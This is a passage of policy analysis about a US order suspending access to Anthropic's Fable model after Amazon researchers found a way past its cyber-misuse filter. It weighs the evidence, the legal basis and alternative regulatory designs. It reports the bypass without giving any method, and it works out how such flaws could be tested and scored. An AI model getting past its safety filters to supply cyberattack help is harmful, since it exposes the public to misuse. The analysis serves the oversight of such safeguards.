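People could have agreed on what Amazon found and still disagreed about whether it justified withdrawing the model. Sacks argued that a flaw that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Anthropic had argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day before Sacks's post, that because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

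Part of this disagreement comes from how Anthropic built the safeguard. It deliberately made Fable's filters block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Because this safety margin works like a guard band, a user who gets past the filter may reach something that it blocks but that isn't dangerous. Anthropic says this is what happened here. Any way past the filter alarmed officials who had understood it as the barrier between the public and Mythos.

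Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with weaker models. In Amazon's tests, Fable identified some software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research.

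If these tests were sound, they show that what Amazon's researchers obtained added little danger. They are weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might have obtained by the same method. An evaluator could have checked this more directly by choosing 40 cyber tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, then counting how many Fable completed once someone had used the method to bypass its safeguards. If Fable failed all 40, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the method works on no more than about 7% of such tasks, assuming the 40 were representative. If Fable completed 20, officials would have had good reason for alarm, even though the original demonstration was harmless.

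Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a flaw on four criteria:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily people can find out about it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the scale's first criterion. An enforcer could use the scale, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies a recall. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting that score high.

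### What stayed private, and what CAISI did

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the danger and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Amazon's report circulated privately. The government published neither a test of its own nor the basis for its suspicion about China. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or because officials had asked it to. This matters because a company that tests a model at the government's request acts much more like an official evaluator.

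CAISI, the government's evaluator, had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and Fall joined technical meetings with Anthropic only on the Monday after the order. CAISI later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, that is awkward for the officials who imposed the controls. But the public has only Anthropic's summary, because officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing assessments.

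A clearinghouse under the 2 June executive order might have handled the report better. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the government was still setting it up, and it would probably sort reports of flaws in AI safeguards by urgency.

### An export control as a safety sanction

Export controls usually stop goods and technical information from leaving the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Lutnick's order restricted access to Fable by nationality, although the worry was that any user might get past its safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, a British hospital would have lost access while an American criminal could have kept it. The order also left Kimi K2.7 available, although according to Anthropic that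 model could find the same software flaws.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic's model weights stay on American servers, so users abroad get access to a capability without ever possessing the technology. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress never designed these powers for publicly available AI systems.

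Before the order, officials asked Anthropic to cooperate, but they didn't issue a binding request for information or require it to strengthen the filter. The government's measures went from most to least severe: what amounted to a recall, then restricted access on 26 June, and finally acceptance of a stronger filter. In the administration's defence, no statute offered it anything milder. An official who believed that attackers could use Fable that weekend had to choose between persuasion and a tool made for another purpose.

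The government took a milder approach to GPT-5.6. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this process should become the long-term default. Eastland and Cook report that OpenAI also made significant changes to the model at the government's request before release. The restriction did less damage than the Fable order because customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that argued, so it had little real freedom to refuse. One person told Axios that the Fable letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

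### The same case under the three designs

These reconstructions are informed guesses. Each assumes that Congress had already passed a law creating that design, and that the evaluators had tested Fable before its release and received Amazon's report on the evening of 11 June. The time limits come from existing rules and proposals where possible.

| | What happened | Combined body | Separated design | Accredited evaluators |
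|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the claim | Amazon and Anthropic, with CAISI at the edge | The body's own evaluators | CAISI | A licensed private evaluator |
| Notice and reply | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A few hours before an urgent order, then ten working days | Anthropic gets CAISI's report when the enforcer does and has five days to reply | Anthropic gets the findings when officials do and has up to 14 days to reply |
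| Interim measure | None short of the full control | A temporary block on some uses, or on the whole model | A 72-hour hold that a court can extend | A provisional order of up to 45 days, if the danger is imminent |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, after a White House debate | The head of the body | A second agency | The Commerce Department |
| Time to a final decision | 18 days | About three weeks | About three weeks, if CAISI isn't busy | Three to six weeks |

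None of the designs would clearly have been faster than the improvised process, which took 18 days. They would mainly have changed what Anthropic knew, what its customers could use in the meantime, and whether anyone tested the claim before the government acted on it.

Under a combined body, the evaluators would probably have reproduced Amazon's result on Friday. The main advantage in this case is that the deciding official could have asked them, before signing an order, whether weaker models could do the same things. The answer might have changed the decision within hours. If still worried, the official could have ordered Anthropic to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while the evaluators ran the 40 tasks.

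A body with the EU's rules might have found this harder. It could have imposed interim measures only if there was an apparent breach, and a flaw in a safeguard that the developer had tested thoroughly may not count as one. In that case, the body would have had to finish its evaluation before acting.

The body would be judging its own earlier work. If it had cleared Fable on 8 June, it would be embarrassed to admit three days later that the filter was dangerously weak. Its staff might then too readily accept Anthropic's argument that the flaw was narrow, and leave an unsafe model on sale.

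The real case somewhat resembled a **separated design**, since CAISI evaluated the model and other officials imposed the sanction. But nobody had to wait for CAISI's findings or respond to them. Under a fully separated design, CAISI might have had five days to report, Anthropic another five to reply, and the enforcer ten to act or publish its reasons for not acting.

A published result would have put pressure on whichever side was wrong. If CAISI had found that eight other models could match everything Amazon got from Fable, the enforcer would have struggled to justify keeping the model offline. Anthropic could hardly have kept calling the flaw minor if CAISI had found that Fable completed half of the 40 tasks.

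But officials were dealing with GPT-5.6 at around the same time, and CAISI was short of money. If CAISI had needed three weeks instead of five days, and the enforcer could not act without its report, a dangerous model would have stayed available for those three weeks. A 72-hour hold based on the enforcer's own evidence would have helped at first but expired before CAISI's report was due. The enforcer would then have had to persuade a court to extend the hold with only Amazon's report as evidence.

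**Accredited evaluators.** Amazon acted as a private evaluator without any of the rules that would bind an accredited one. It had no licence to test, it is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its chief executive could take a finding straight to the Treasury Secretary. Under this design, Amazon would have sent its report to a licensed evaluator that already knew Fable's safeguards and held no shares in Anthropic.

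That familiarity is the design's advantage. The evaluator could have started on Thursday night and perhaps finished the 40 tasks over the weekend. If other companies had sent in their own reports, as at least five did, the Commerce Department could have distributed them among several firms.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that agreed with Anthropic would not have reported an imminent catastrophe, so the Commerce Secretary would have had no basis for an order. Fable would have stayed on sale while Anthropic took up to 14 days to explain its corrections and the evaluator took up to seven more to assess them. That would have been a good outcome if Anthropic was right about the flaw, but if it was wrong, the main obstacle to stopping the model would have been an evaluator that Anthropic had hired and that had approved the filter a few days earlier. Trahan's November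 changes would help, because officials would assign the evaluator and could order a fix before the danger became imminent.

### Leaving the model available during the check

Whichever design a legislature chose, someone would have had to decide on that Friday whether people could keep using Fable while the tests ran. The cost comparison for uncertain scores applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the flaw is truly dangerous and that switching Fable off costs everyone $20 million a day. Let D be the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Switching it off is worthwhile when

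0.05 × D > 0.95 × $20 million,

which means when D is above $380 million. If the authority could instead block only security-related requests, at a cost of $1 million a day, and this worked equally well, the block would be worthwhile when D is above $19 million.

An interim measure that causes little disruption is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence. One would probably have been possible for Fable, because the model already sent some requests to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic could presumably have rerouted more types of requests overnight. Blocking the exact method Amazon found took longer because Anthropic had to train a new filter.

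The narrow block might not work as well, though, because someone who could get past the old filter might also get past the wider one. On the first evening, nobody outside Anthropic and Amazon knew much about how the method worked. An authority worried about this could switch the whole model off for the three or four days the 40-task test might take, then use the result to choose between a narrower block and a longer suspension.
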